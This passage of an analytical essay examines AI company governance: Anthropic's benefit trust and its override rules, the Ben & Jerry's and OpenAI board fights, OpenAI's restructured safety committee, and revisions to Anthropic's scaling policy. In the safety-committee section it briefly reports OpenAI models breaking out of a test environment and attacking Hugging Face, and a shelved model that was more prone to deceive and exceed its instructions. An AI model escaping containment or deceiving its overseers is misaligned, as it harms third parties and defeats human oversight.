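- loops found no override at all in the September charter. The charter did allow the conversion of Class T stock into ordinary shares, but only with the trust's own consent and supermajorities of several other classes.
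- Mowshowitz, after reading the October registration statement, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

Some of the conflict goes away because the charter and the trust agreement are separate documents. The trust agreement was secret at the time, and loops inferred that the override must be there, so an 85 percent rule could have existed without appearing in the charter. Mowshowitz was reading a later filing, from when the company was about to issue two new classes of stock. One of them, Class E, gives employees votes on only a few matters, which Popular AI summarizes as specified protections. Such limited votes would be a natural way to give employees a part in overriding the trust.

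Most likely, the 85 percent figure applied to the private company, and a joint vote of founders and employees replaced it or was added to it at the public offering. It is unclear how large a majority of employees the rule requires and whether ordinary stockholders also vote. The binding text should be in the trust and founder agreements, which *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists as exhibits 99.1 and 99.2 of the October filing.

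The arithmetic shows how much depends on the wording. Suppose the rule did require 85 percent of the general vote. The founders' Class F share has 50.1 percent, so everyone else together has at most 49.9 percent. Even if every other stockholder agreed, they would fall short by 35.1 points:

85 − 49.9 = 35.1

The founders could not reach 85 percent with that share alone either. They would need another 34.9 points, which is about 70 percent of the Class A votes:

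(85 − 50.1) ÷ 49.9 ≈ 0.70

Part of that would come from the founders themselves, who held about 240 million Class A shares each in October.

If the rule counted shares instead of votes, Class F would hardly matter because it is only one share. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5 percent of the company, into a fund for charitable purposes, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion. The founders' 1.7 billion or so would then be about 10 percent. The other holders, with 90 percent, could override both the trust and the founders if nearly all of them agreed, but any holder with a little over 5 percent could block them. Amazon and Google each own far more than that. This reading is less likely because it would give a say to Class N holders, who generally have no vote, but it shows that the effect of an 85 percent threshold depends on what is counted.

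If Mowshowitz is right, outside investors cannot carry out an override at all. The founders can, but only if enough employees join them.

### Whose pressure the trust can resist

The structure protects Anthropic well against its outside stockholders. An activist fund that bought a tenth of all Class A shares would have about 5 percent of the general vote and could not elect any directors. According to Zinner's account of the prospectus, Amazon and Google together owned about 28 percent of the company after the offering, and they have no general vote. Their stock would turn into Class A if they sold it to an unrelated buyer, but all Class A stock together can never exceed 49.9 percent of the general vote, so someone who bought every share on the market would still not control the company. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic warned investors in its registration statement that Class A votes would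 generally not affect stockholder decisions or board elections.

The trust is in a weaker position against the founders. Founders hold the two top management jobs, so they would probably make or approve any decision to drop a refusal policy. If the trustees responded by replacing directors, the founders could ask employees to help them overrule the trust. Sensible trustees would therefore avoid a fight unless they expected much of the staff to support them.

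Employees could still be a serious check. Many may have joined because of the company's safety promises, and founders who wanted to break such a promise would have to win them over. But employees depend on the company for their pay, and they lose their Class E stock if they leave to work for a competitor. Someone who resigned in protest and joined another AI developer would therefore lose their vote when it was most needed.

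Some outside pressure on Anthropic does not depend on a stockholder vote. Zinner reports that Anthropic owed $70.7 billion under its contracts for the twelve months after September 30, 2026, out of roughly $900 billion in longer commitments, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. Suppliers and lenders have contractual rights over when financing becomes available and what happens if Anthropic misses a rent payment. Zinner notes that these rights don't show that a supplier has ever used them as leverage. Still, a company with bills that large needs revenue, and a trustee can do little about that. A government can also threaten the company with the loss of its contracts without owning any shares.

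### What the trust has done so far

The trust's documented actions are mostly appointments. It has elected directors and chosen its own new members. It also contributed a closing commentary to the 2026 *Public Benefit Report*, Anthropic's assessment of its own progress toward its mission (Anthropic, 2026), and reportedly advised the company on the limited release of its Mythos model. If so, the trustees were consulted on an important decision, but when their advice agrees with what managers already want, we learn little about what would happen if the two disagreed.

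There is no documented case of the trust removing a director or publicly opposing management. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development in February 2026, the same month the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board, but there is no record of the trust's role in that decision. Outsiders cannot tell whether the trustees agreed with the change, objected in private, or had no real chance to object, so the episode does not show how strongly the trust would defend a refusal policy.

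### The critics and the designers

The best-known criticism of the trust is Zach Stein-Perlman's 2024 essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. He complained that Anthropic cited the trust as evidence that it would put safety above profit but kept the details secret. Stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and Anthropic had not shown that the trustees could do anything the stockholders disliked. Even an honest drafter could easily leave such a trust without practical power, because it is hard to design one that can act against people with enormous sums at stake.

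In early October 2026, loops was still asking Anthropic to publish the trust agreement, along with a separate voting agreement that might bind the trust to elect directors in certain ways. On October 22, the Wall Street Journal article in Bilanz called the trust opaque. Four days later, Anthropic filed the trust agreement with its registration statement. The filing answers much of the complaint, but for three years before it, employees and customers who relied on the trust had to assume it was strong without seeing the agreement. In Schelling's example, by contrast, the house seller gave way because she knew of the buyer's bet.

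The trust's designers respond to the criticism that it is weak by saying they made it possible to override on purpose. In 2023 Anthropic called the trust an experiment and said it was not yet ready to hold it out as an example for others. The company wanted the trust to be hard to undo while the stakes were high, but it also thought that few people get such a structure right on the first try. Trustees can make mistakes too, and they choose their own successors, so without an override nobody could correct a trust that had gone badly wrong. This is a reasonable case for having some override, but it does not explain why the people best placed to use it should be the founders, whose decisions the trust may one day need to resist. Anthropic argues that the seven founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission," which may be true but does not restrain them.

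The trust's unusual legal form also affects who can hold the trustees to their duty. Most trusts exist for the benefit of particular people, who can sue if the trustees neglect them. The LTBT is instead a "purpose trust," whose aim is to see that Anthropic responsibly balances the three interests its directors must weigh. According to Morley and colleagues, the trust agreement can be enforced by the company and by groups of stockholders who have held enough of the stock for long enough, but not by members of the public. A trustee who let a refusal policy lapse would therefore face little risk of a lawsuit, since the people able to sue would mostly have profited from the change.

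## What happened when mission boards used their power

Anthropic's trust is untested in an open conflict, but mission boards at two other companies with outside investors have entered one. Ben & Jerry's independent board tried to end ice cream sales in the territories Israel has occupied since 1967, and lost within a year. OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive and lost within a week. In both cases, the board's opponents won without changing the documents that gave it its power.

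### Ben & Jerry's

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and ran it partly for social and environmental causes. By 1999 its stock had fallen nearly half from its peak, and in 2000 the consumer goods company Unilever bought it. To close the deal, Unilever accepted an unusual board at Ben & Jerry's. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, by the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026), is the fullest account of what followed. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes, and the paper relies heavily on court filings in which each side argued its own case.

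Unilever filled two of the board's eleven seats, one of them with Ben & Jerry's chief executive, whom it also appointed. The other nine directors chose their own successors, and only a majority of them could have one removed. The board had primary responsibility for the company's "historical social mission" and the integrity of its brand, and could block uses of the trademark that it reasonably found inconsistent with the brand. Unilever controlled finances, operations and nearly everything else. The merger agreement also entitled Ben & Jerry's to a court order against breaches, so the board did not have to rely on someone else to sue.

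For two decades the board's disagreements with Unilever stayed private. According to the board, the chief executive proposed closing a plant in Waterbury, Vermont, in 2008, but Unilever kept it open after the directors objected that closing it would devastate the local economy. If that is right, the board changed an expensive business decision without a public dispute.

The public fight was over Israel, where businessman Avi Zinger had made and sold Ben & Jerry's ice cream under license since the late 1980s. On July 19, 2021, the company announced that it would stop selling in the occupied territories and would not renew Zinger's license when it expired at the end of 2022. The board had pushed this through against Unilever's wishes. The chief executive, who answered to Unilever, also promised that the brand would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The board had not agreed to this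 promise and told NBC so the same day. Its position was awkward because Israeli law apparently barred companies from selling in Israel while refusing to sell in the settlements.

Fried and Reiter think the board went beyond its mandate. The company's articles described the mission as "nonpartisan" and listed priorities such as sustainable farming and philanthropy. But the articles also included eliminating injustices in "international communities," wording vague enough that the directors could extend the promise they were guarding and argue that they were still within their mandate.

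More than thirty American states had laws against investing in or doing business with companies that boycott Israel, and at least half a dozen ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. Zinger sued, and in June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him the whole business in Israel and the territories, including the Hebrew and Arabic versions of the brand. His license had six months left, but as the owner he could sell there indefinitely.

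The board sued Unilever the following month but did not get the sale reversed. In a settlement that December, Unilever promised $5 million over two years to human rights groups that the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, would choose with Unilever's consent. It also agreed to buy from a Palestinian almond collective. Unilever rejected Mittal's first choice of groups, an arbitrator found the rejection reasonable, and the board sued again over the settlement in November 2024. In June 2025 Unilever cut off its funding of roughly $5 million a year to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, saying that the foundation's trustees had resisted an audit.

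Unilever finished spinning off its ice cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company in December 2025. Magnum amended Ben & Jerry's bylaws to set a nine-year term limit that counted past service, which disqualified Mittal and two other directors. It also required directors to sign its code of business integrity. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign, leaving only the two company appointees. Magnum has reportedly said it will appoint a new independent chair, who will choose new directors. The former directors are challenging the bylaw changes in court. If they lose, Magnum will have used new rules on who may serve to remove a board that supposedly only its own members could remove.

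A few months before the spin-off, van den Hoek (2025), in *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers*, called the board's composition "surprisingly resilient" and judged that it protected the mission better than contractual promises did. That was a fair reading of the previous twenty-five years, but the directors' seats had survived mainly because Unilever could get what it wanted without taking them away. Unilever controlled operations, so it could sell the disputed business over the board's objection and leave the board to contest the sale afterward.

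### What the dispute cost Unilever

Fried and Reiter report that Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value in a very short period around the announcement. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, puts the fall at $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. Neither number measures the effect of the board's decision. Fried and Reiter's sources note that Unilever released disappointing results in the same week, when rising commodity prices were squeezing its margins. The longer period also includes January 2022, when investors reacted badly to Unilever's failed attempt to buy the drugmaker GSK's consumer health business.

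The pension funds' sales were too small to explain much of the fall directly. New York's fund held $111 million of Unilever stock when the company was worth about $150 billion, so its stake was less than a tenth of 1 percent. Gioino's total for all the states, almost $1 billion, is under 1 percent. The publicity may have frightened other investors, but nobody has separated its effect from that of the other bad news. Unilever's chief executive also announced his retirement in 2022, after the GSK bid had failed and the activist investor Nelson Peltz had joined the board.

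Because of the board, Unilever certainly faced years of litigation and a good deal of political trouble, and lost its Israeli ice cream business. The evidence that the board destroyed $10 billion or more is much weaker.

### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015. When donations proved too small for its plans, it moved its business into a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and began taking investors' money. Microsoft eventually held 49 percent of the subsidiary and committed up to $13 billion. OpenAI told investors that they might lose everything and should view their money "in the spirit of a donation." The nonprofit's directors, who chose their own successors, controlled the whole subsidiary. On paper, they had much more power than the directors at Ben & Jerry's, who had authority over only a few subjects.

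On November 17, 2023, the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Press reports also described directors' fears that he was commercializing the technology too fast, but the role of safety in the decision remains disputed. Microsoft learned of the dismissal only minutes beforehand.

Microsoft and other investors pressed for Altman's return. When the board appointed another interim chief executive instead, Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and colleagues who wanted to join him. On November 20, about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter saying they would leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman came back. The signers included Ilya Sutskever, a director who had helped dismiss Altman, and Mira Murati, the board's first choice as interim chief executive. Two days later the board gave in and Altman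 returned. Every director except Adam D'Angelo left, and Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings.

The directors could legally fire Altman, but they had little control over the staff, capital and computing power that made OpenAI valuable. The staff could quit, the money came from investors who wanted Altman back, and OpenAI trained and ran its models on Microsoft's cloud computers. Many employees also had their own money at stake, because the investment firm Thrive Capital had been preparing to buy their shares at a company valuation of about $86 billion.

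During the crisis, a director told an OpenAI executive that destroying the company could be consistent with the board's mission. That might have been true if doing so would have stopped the work. But the same people would have continued it at Microsoft, with no nonprofit overseeing them, so the board could not have stopped the work even by carrying out its most extreme threat.

A board that wanted to keep a refusal policy might have an easier time. Employees are less likely to walk out over a lost contract than over the sudden dismissal of a popular chief executive, and some would probably take the board's side. The directors also weakened their position by explaining so little. Still, a board that intends to overrule management needs to know beforehand who would keep working for it and who would keep funding the company.

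### Too little or too much

Critics usually complain that mission guardians do too little. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, an unsigned note that the Harvard Law Review published in 2025, makes this case. As Fried and Reiter summarize it, the note describes employees paid in stock as "superstakeholders" who will care more about profit than about the mission, and concludes that a drift toward profit may be inevitable. OpenAI's next steps fit that prediction. In December 2024, with a new board in place, it announced a plan to end both the nonprofit's control of the business and the limit on investors' profits. The Japanese investor SoftBank had made new funding conditional on removing that limit.

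Fried and Reiter accept that guardians may do too little, but warn that they may also do too much. Under their "double trouble" test, guardians fail if they harm or endanger investors and also bring about the opposite of what they wanted. Because the second condition is judged by the guardians' own aims, Fried and Reiter don't have to decide whether those aims were good. They think the boards of Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI both meet the test. Ben & Jerry's ice cream can now stay on sale in Israel indefinitely. At OpenAI, Altman kept his job, most of the directors lost theirs, and Sutskever, Murati and other safety-minded researchers eventually left, some to start competing companies.

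Fried and Reiter therefore defend an override threshold like Anthropic's, which they call a "kill switch." In their view, guardians who know that a supermajority of investors can remove them will probably avoid reckless moves. They don't expect investors to use this power when humanity really is at risk, partly because of how the public and the government might react. They concede that the kill switch also makes guardians more likely to do too little.

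Their evidence is thin, because they count only three companies that have combined outside investors with guardians whose mission conflicts sharply with profit, and the third is Anthropic. They exclude Hershey and the drugmaker Novo Nordisk, whose controlling bodies need profits to fund a school and medical research, and Patagonia and Bosch, which have no outside investors. The exclusions are sensible, but they leave two failures and no case in which an override threshold restrained anyone.

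Whether the guardians succeeded also depends on how one describes their aims. The Ben & Jerry's directors failed completely if they wanted the ice cream off the shelves, but they partly succeeded if they mainly wanted their own company to stop doing business in the settlements, since the seller is now a separate firm without rights to the English-language trademarks. OpenAI's directors clearly failed to get a chief executive they trusted. Whether they made AI less safe depends partly on what the departed researchers do at their new companies, and some of those researchers might have left anyway.

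OpenAI's investors nearly suffered heavy losses but did well afterward. By September 2026, the nonprofit's stake, originally 26 percent of the company, was worth nearly $200 billion, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of critics monitoring OpenAI's restructuring.

It is at least as plausible that the guardians had too little power for the fights they started. Unilever got around one board because it ran the business, and staff and investors reversed the other board's decision in five days without a formal override. A formal override would have made both boards weaker still. It might also have made them more cautious, which could have helped them, since a board that starts a fight it cannot win may damage its own cause. This is the stronger part of Fried and Reiter's argument.

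### The Reuters Founders Share

An older example, which Fried and Reiter do not discuss, ended in a bargain. In 1941 the owners of the news agency Reuters adopted principles to protect its independence, including a rule that it should never pass into the hands of any one interest, group or faction. When Reuters sold shares to the public in 1984, it gave a body of trustees a single Founders Share that could outvote all the others if someone tried to take control. The company's rules also barred anyone from owning 15 percent or more.

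In 2007 the Canadian company Thomson agreed to buy Reuters, in a deal that would give the Thomson family's holding company, Woodbridge, about 53 percent of the combined business. The trustees could have opposed the deal, but they made an exception for Woodbridge. In return, the principles and the Founders Share would cover all of Thomson Reuters, and Woodbridge promised its support.

The trustees had leverage because the buyer had to come to them and offer something. But they agreed to waive the ownership limit, their most concrete protection, in exchange for applying broader principles to a larger company. That may have been a good decision for Reuters, which faced strong competition in financial data. An AI company's guardians could face a similar choice if a buyer offered to keep its mission statement but wanted an exception to one of its refusal policies.

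### OpenAI's arrangement since October 2025

In May 2025, OpenAI dropped its plan to end nonprofit control after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based. Both officials supervise charities. That October, they accepted a different restructuring, in which the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group.

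The Foundation alone appoints OpenAI Group's directors, and it can remove any of them. Investors who hold two-thirds of the remaining votes can remove up to a third of the directors in a year, but the Foundation then chooses the replacements. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its public benefit or sell itself. Stockholders cannot vote to abolish these powers, however large their majority.

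OpenAI Group's charter is stricter than Delaware's ordinary balancing rule because it lets directors consider only the mission on safety and security issues. A director who argued for releasing a dangerous model because it would bring in revenue would violate the charter. But if the director argued instead that wide access to powerful AI benefits humanity, it would be hard to prove that revenue was the real reason.

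The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can approve or reject the company's actions on those issues. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the committee can halt a model's release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend OpenAI Group's board meetings but cannot be a member of the board.

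How much of this protects a refusal policy depends on what counts as "safety and security," and OpenAI has not published its interpretation. As at Anthropic, a rule about biological weapons fits that phrase more clearly than one about surveillance, which a government agency could carry out with an already released model. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose whether the committee reviewed the company's Pentagon contract.

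The Foundation could also give its control away. Its power over appointments comes from a special class of stock, and OpenAI's memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General (2025) leaves the decision to surrender that stock to the Foundation's board. In September 2026 every member of that board except Kolter was also a director of OpenAI Group. If the company asked the Foundation to surrender the stock, nearly the same people would make the request and decide whether to grant it. OpenAI had agreed to have a second director who served only the Foundation by late October, but had not named one as of September.

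### Who can enforce the mission

The main outside enforcers are the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity." The California memorandum requires 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a change to OpenAI Group's mission, or the loss of its own right to appoint directors. This gives the state time to go to court before the change takes effect. The state can also hire experts to review the change at the Foundation's expense. A court in San Francisco settles disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

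OpenAI did not choose these officials, cannot remove them and does not pay them in stock. That makes them more independent than any trustee or director, and they have already forced the company to abandon one attempt to end its nonprofit's control. The founders chose the nonprofit form in 2015, and ten years later that choice bound managers who would have preferred a different structure.

Enforcement also depends on officials' time and political interests. Fried and Reiter cite the law professor Roberto Tallarita's observation that attorneys general are generally too busy and understaffed to police nonprofits properly. California also had an economic interest in OpenAI staying. The memorandum emphasizes the jobs OpenAI brings to the state, and its first commitment is that the company will keep its headquarters there. Fried told Gioino that if OpenAI's structure got in the way of a public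 offering, he would not be surprised to see the company go back to the attorneys general for easier terms.

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, tried to enforce its founding mission in court. He sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and another founder, Greg Brockman, had broken an agreement made when OpenAI began. He dropped that case and filed a similar one two months later. A federal jury ruled against him on May 18, 2026. A jury verdict sets no precedent, so it did not settle whether another founder or donor could enforce a charity's original purpose. For now, the verdict means that people who think OpenAI has strayed from its mission depend on the attorneys general.

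### The safety committee's record

When the restructuring was announced, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. His claim overlooked Altman's dismissal, though the dismissal could also be seen as supporting it. Kolter testified at the trial that the Foundation's safety committee had formally requested two model delays and had caused others by asking for more information. He said there had been no pushback.

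So the committee does use its power, at least to impose delays. The lack of pushback could mean that managers respect the committee, or that it asks only for things they can easily accept. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have their own staff to help oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organization.

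A committee like this can act only on what it knows. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and the company took about a week to realize its own models were responsible. OpenAI then said the committee would oversee its investigation. It is not known whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warning signs.

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was more prone than earlier ones to deceive and to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task. It is unclear whether the committee had any part in the decision. The committee's questions alone had held up models before,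 so it could have influenced the decision without a formal order. But if the company's own safety staff and managers had already decided against the release, the committee had nothing to veto. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) calls the decision "seemingly unilateral" and credits OpenAI for it, but argues that a private company should not be the one making it.

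## Public pledges and the laws that enforce them

A company can also commit itself by making a public pledge. The pledge holds only if breaking it would embarrass the company or bring a legal penalty. It gives nobody a vote or a board seat, and the company can usually rewrite it.

The best-documented example is Anthropic's promise to stop building stronger models whenever its safeguards fell behind, which it made in September 2023 and dropped in February 2026. The promise covered training and release, and Anthropic did not drop any refusal rule along with it. But the case is still good evidence about public pledges in general, because Anthropic published each version of the text, and the company's defenders and critics have explained their reasoning at length.

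### The promise and its revision clause

In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) defined AI Safety Levels, loosely modeled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A model would reach the third level, for instance, if access to it substantially increased the risk of a deliberate catastrophe. Anthropic would then have to protect it against theft by criminals and could not release it until thorough testing had found no risk of catastrophe. The company promised to pause training or delay release if it became able to build models before it could supply the safeguards, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to do so.

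Anthropic also said it would not use the dangers that other companies' models already posed as an excuse when it judged how much danger its own model added. The fact that those models posed a catastrophic risk, it wrote, "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to." *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's response to the British government's call for such policies, described the pause commitment as perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect."

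Anthropic's 2023 policy gave the company two ways out of its commitments. In an "extreme emergency," such as a rogue state racing toward a global catastrophe, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions after consulting governments, and would explain its decision publicly as far as possible. It could also amend the policy. The board had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust before approving a change but did not need its consent, and the company had to publish the change before acting on it. Anthropic expected most updates to be small.

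### Small changes before the large one

Anthropic rewrote the policy in October 2024. On its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026), the company reported that it had finished one round of safety tests three days after the three-month deadline. The lapse was trivial and the company disclosed it voluntarily, but it responded by loosening the commitment. The new version extended the deadline to six months because Anthropic thought rushing made the tests worse.

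The emergency exception also grew. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organization GovAI, reports that from the policy's second version on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own systems, and press the US government to regulate.

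In May 2025, Anthropic switched on its third-level safeguards and narrowed its third-level security standard so that it no longer covered employees with trusted access to a model's weights. The company argued that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from large numbers of outside users. The revised version still committed Anthropic to withdrawing a model from use or deleting its weights if it could not protect the model adequately, even with temporary measures.

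Another threshold concerned models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have had to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On February 10, 2026, the company announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that this was becoming difficult to rule out confidently. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the threshold with a much higher one and dropped the requirement. The timing looks bad, although the company had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

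### Version 3.0 and after

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the stricter safeguards for future models are now recommendations for the industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" on its own.

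Anthropic has dropped its general promise to pause, but it still promises to delay a highly capable model if it clearly leads every competitor, or if it has strong evidence that all its close competitors have strong safeguards that it has yet to match. Neither promise applies when a careless rival is close behind, which is when a pause would put Anthropic at the greatest disadvantage.

In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments." If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from other developers' models, the board and the trust must both approve the report. This gives the trustees a veto on paper, but the board can, after consulting them, rewrite the policy that grants it.

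The notice period was never long and is now slightly shorter. Anthropic previously had to publish a new version before it took effect, but can now publish it on the day it takes effect.

Anthropic kept the part of the policy closest to refusals. It promised to maintain or improve its existing protections against people using Claude to make chemical or biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. These protections include filters that block dangerous answers even when a user has tricked the model into giving them.

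By July 8, 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had reached version 3.4, its ninth version in less than three years. Some of the changes listed in its changelog since February strengthen the policy, and others weaken it. In April the company added that it would "strongly consider pausing" even where no commitment required it, and later that month it let the trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. In July it reduced the group guaranteed a completely unredacted report from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. It also specified that AI could dramatically speed up research without crossing the research threshold, as long as overall progress was not accelerating.

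### The case against binding oneself

Anthropic said it made the change because of competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened. The argument may be right, but it is close to the excuse the company had rejected in 2023, and any developer that is not far ahead of the others can use it.

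Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, makes a broader case in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He helped the evaluation group METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic in January 2025. He is also married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, so he is not a neutral source, but he gives the fullest account of how the old policy worked inside the company.

Karnofsky objects to the idea that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast," though he accepts that the company is responsible for giving people this impression. In his view, nobody knew enough in 2023 to choose the right commitments. The next level of security would probably have required protecting models from state-backed hackers, and he sees no way to do that within a couple of years except by pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down almost as much.

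He doubts that such a pause would persuade anyone else to stop, because the evidence of danger is so unclear. When Anthropic switched on its third-level safeguards in May 2025, it could no longer show that the risk from biological weapons was low. Nine months later, after a large controlled trial, it still could not show that the risk was high. A company that stopped work on evidence like that might seem to be raising a false alarm.

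If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, its pledge would have forced it to slow down or stop. Karnofsky also says he felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities" as a result, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls. This is one employee's impression, and it supports the change he wanted, but it is more believable because it is awkward for a company to admit.

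The problem arises whenever a company must decide that a costly rule applies to it before the rule takes effect. A refusal policy limited to models "capable of mass surveillance" would have the same weakness. A flat ban on selling to anyone for mass surveillance would not require such a decision.

Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into giving forbidden help) without something very like the old policy, and he counts this as one clear success. The work needed many teams with other priorities, and a public goal made it harder for any of them to neglect it. Colleagues considering a change to the filters would point out that they would have to explain it in the next public report. So the pledge changed what staff did even though the company could amend it at any time, at least while the goal was achievable and managers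 wanted to reach it.

### The people who relied on it

Few of the critics argue that Anthropic should have kept the promise at any cost. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that the company should answer for having made it. Mowshowitz takes a similar view in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* and collects evidence that people had understood the policy as a promise.

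Habryka recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast. When someone complained online that the conditions for a pause were unclear, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied that they were "very clear" and quoted the text in bold. Hubinger has since said he meant that the policy drew clear lines, not that the lines would never move. Another critic, Ruben Bloom, says employees used to justify working at Anthropic by telling him it was committed to not pushing the frontier of AI. After the company's models reached the frontier, employees offered the scaling policy as reassurance instead.

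Karnofsky has answered that he has seen few specific accounts of who promised what, or of who made important plans because of it. His request for specifics is reasonable, since most of the evidence is recollection of private conversations. But Anthropic did benefit from people's trust in the pledge. By 2026, some had already accepted jobs or softened their criticism because of it, and Anthropic could not lose those benefits by changing the text. Kydland and Prescott described this problem as time inconsistency.

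Both sides agree that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy. It amended the policy rather than use its exception for reckless competitors, which would have required it to announce that AI systems, including its own, were dangerous and to lobby for regulation. The amendment clause imposed no such public duties. Karnofsky thinks that keeping the old text until the exception applied would have left the company with two incompatible plans, and that invoking the exception would have alarmed nobody.

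Williams and Freund eventually sided with Anthropic, after a "rather negative" first reaction. They had never thought a pause likely, and they prefer an honest retreat to a promise the company would not have kept. They also worry about the eleven other companies that have adopted similar frameworks, which can now cite Anthropic's reasons to justify weakening their own promises without copying its new reports.

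### OpenAI and Google drop refused uses

Two other reversals did concern refused uses. Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policies listed "military and warfare" and weapons development among prohibited activities. That day, OpenAI replaced them with a shorter set that dropped the military ban but still barred customers from using its services to harm people or to develop or use weapons. OpenAI's note on the update described the new policies as clearer and did not mention the military. The journalist Sam Biddle reported the deletion in The Intercept two days later. OpenAI then said that some national security uses fitted its mission, such as work on cybersecurity tools with the Pentagon's research agency.

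Google had made its pledge in 2018, after thousands of employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project that used AI to analyze drone footage. Its AI Principles listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose was to injure people and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms," but said the list might evolve. On February 4, 2025, Google published new principles without the list. Demis Hassabis, who heads its AI laboratory, and his colleague James Manyika wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together on national security, but they did not discuss the deleted pledge.

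| Reversal | Earlier pledge | What replaced it | Notice and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2024 | No military or warfare use | A narrower ban on harm and weapons | None beforehand; a note about clarity, with further reasons after press reports |
| Google, February 2025 | No weapons; no surveillance that violates international norms | General promises of human oversight and respect for human rights | None beforehand; an essay about democracy and competition |
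| Anthropic, February 2026 | Pause if safeguards lag | Conditional delays, public goals and Risk Reports | None beforehand; long public explanations and an archive of old versions |

Anthropic was by far the most open of the three companies about what it had changed, and Mowshowitz thanks it for that. But none of them gave outsiders time to object before the change took effect, and no regulator penalized any of them for it. Any harm they suffered was to their reputation with customers, employees and investors.

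OpenAI and Google both later won military contracts. OpenAI announced a partnership with the weapons maker Anduril in December 2024 to help defend American forces against drones, and in June 2025 the Pentagon gave it a contract worth up to $200 million. Google received one of the same size the following month. Google had worked with the military under its old principles, and the Pentagon's interest in AI was growing anyway, so these contracts don't prove that the companies changed their policies for the money. But OpenAI's original wording would have been very hard to reconcile with a contract for military uses. Under the new wording, OpenAI could argue that shooting down drones protects people and so isn't the kind of harm the policy forbids.

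### How well companies keep voluntary promises

Three reversals are weak evidence of how often companies keep their word. Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen companies made eight commitments negotiated by the Biden administration, with no penalties for breaking them. They promised, for example, to test models before release, protect unreleased model weights, help people identify AI-generated content and report what their models could and could not do.

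The researchers broke the eight commitments into specific criteria and gave each company credit for what its public disclosures showed. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, but the average was 53 percent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent, with eleven scoring zero.

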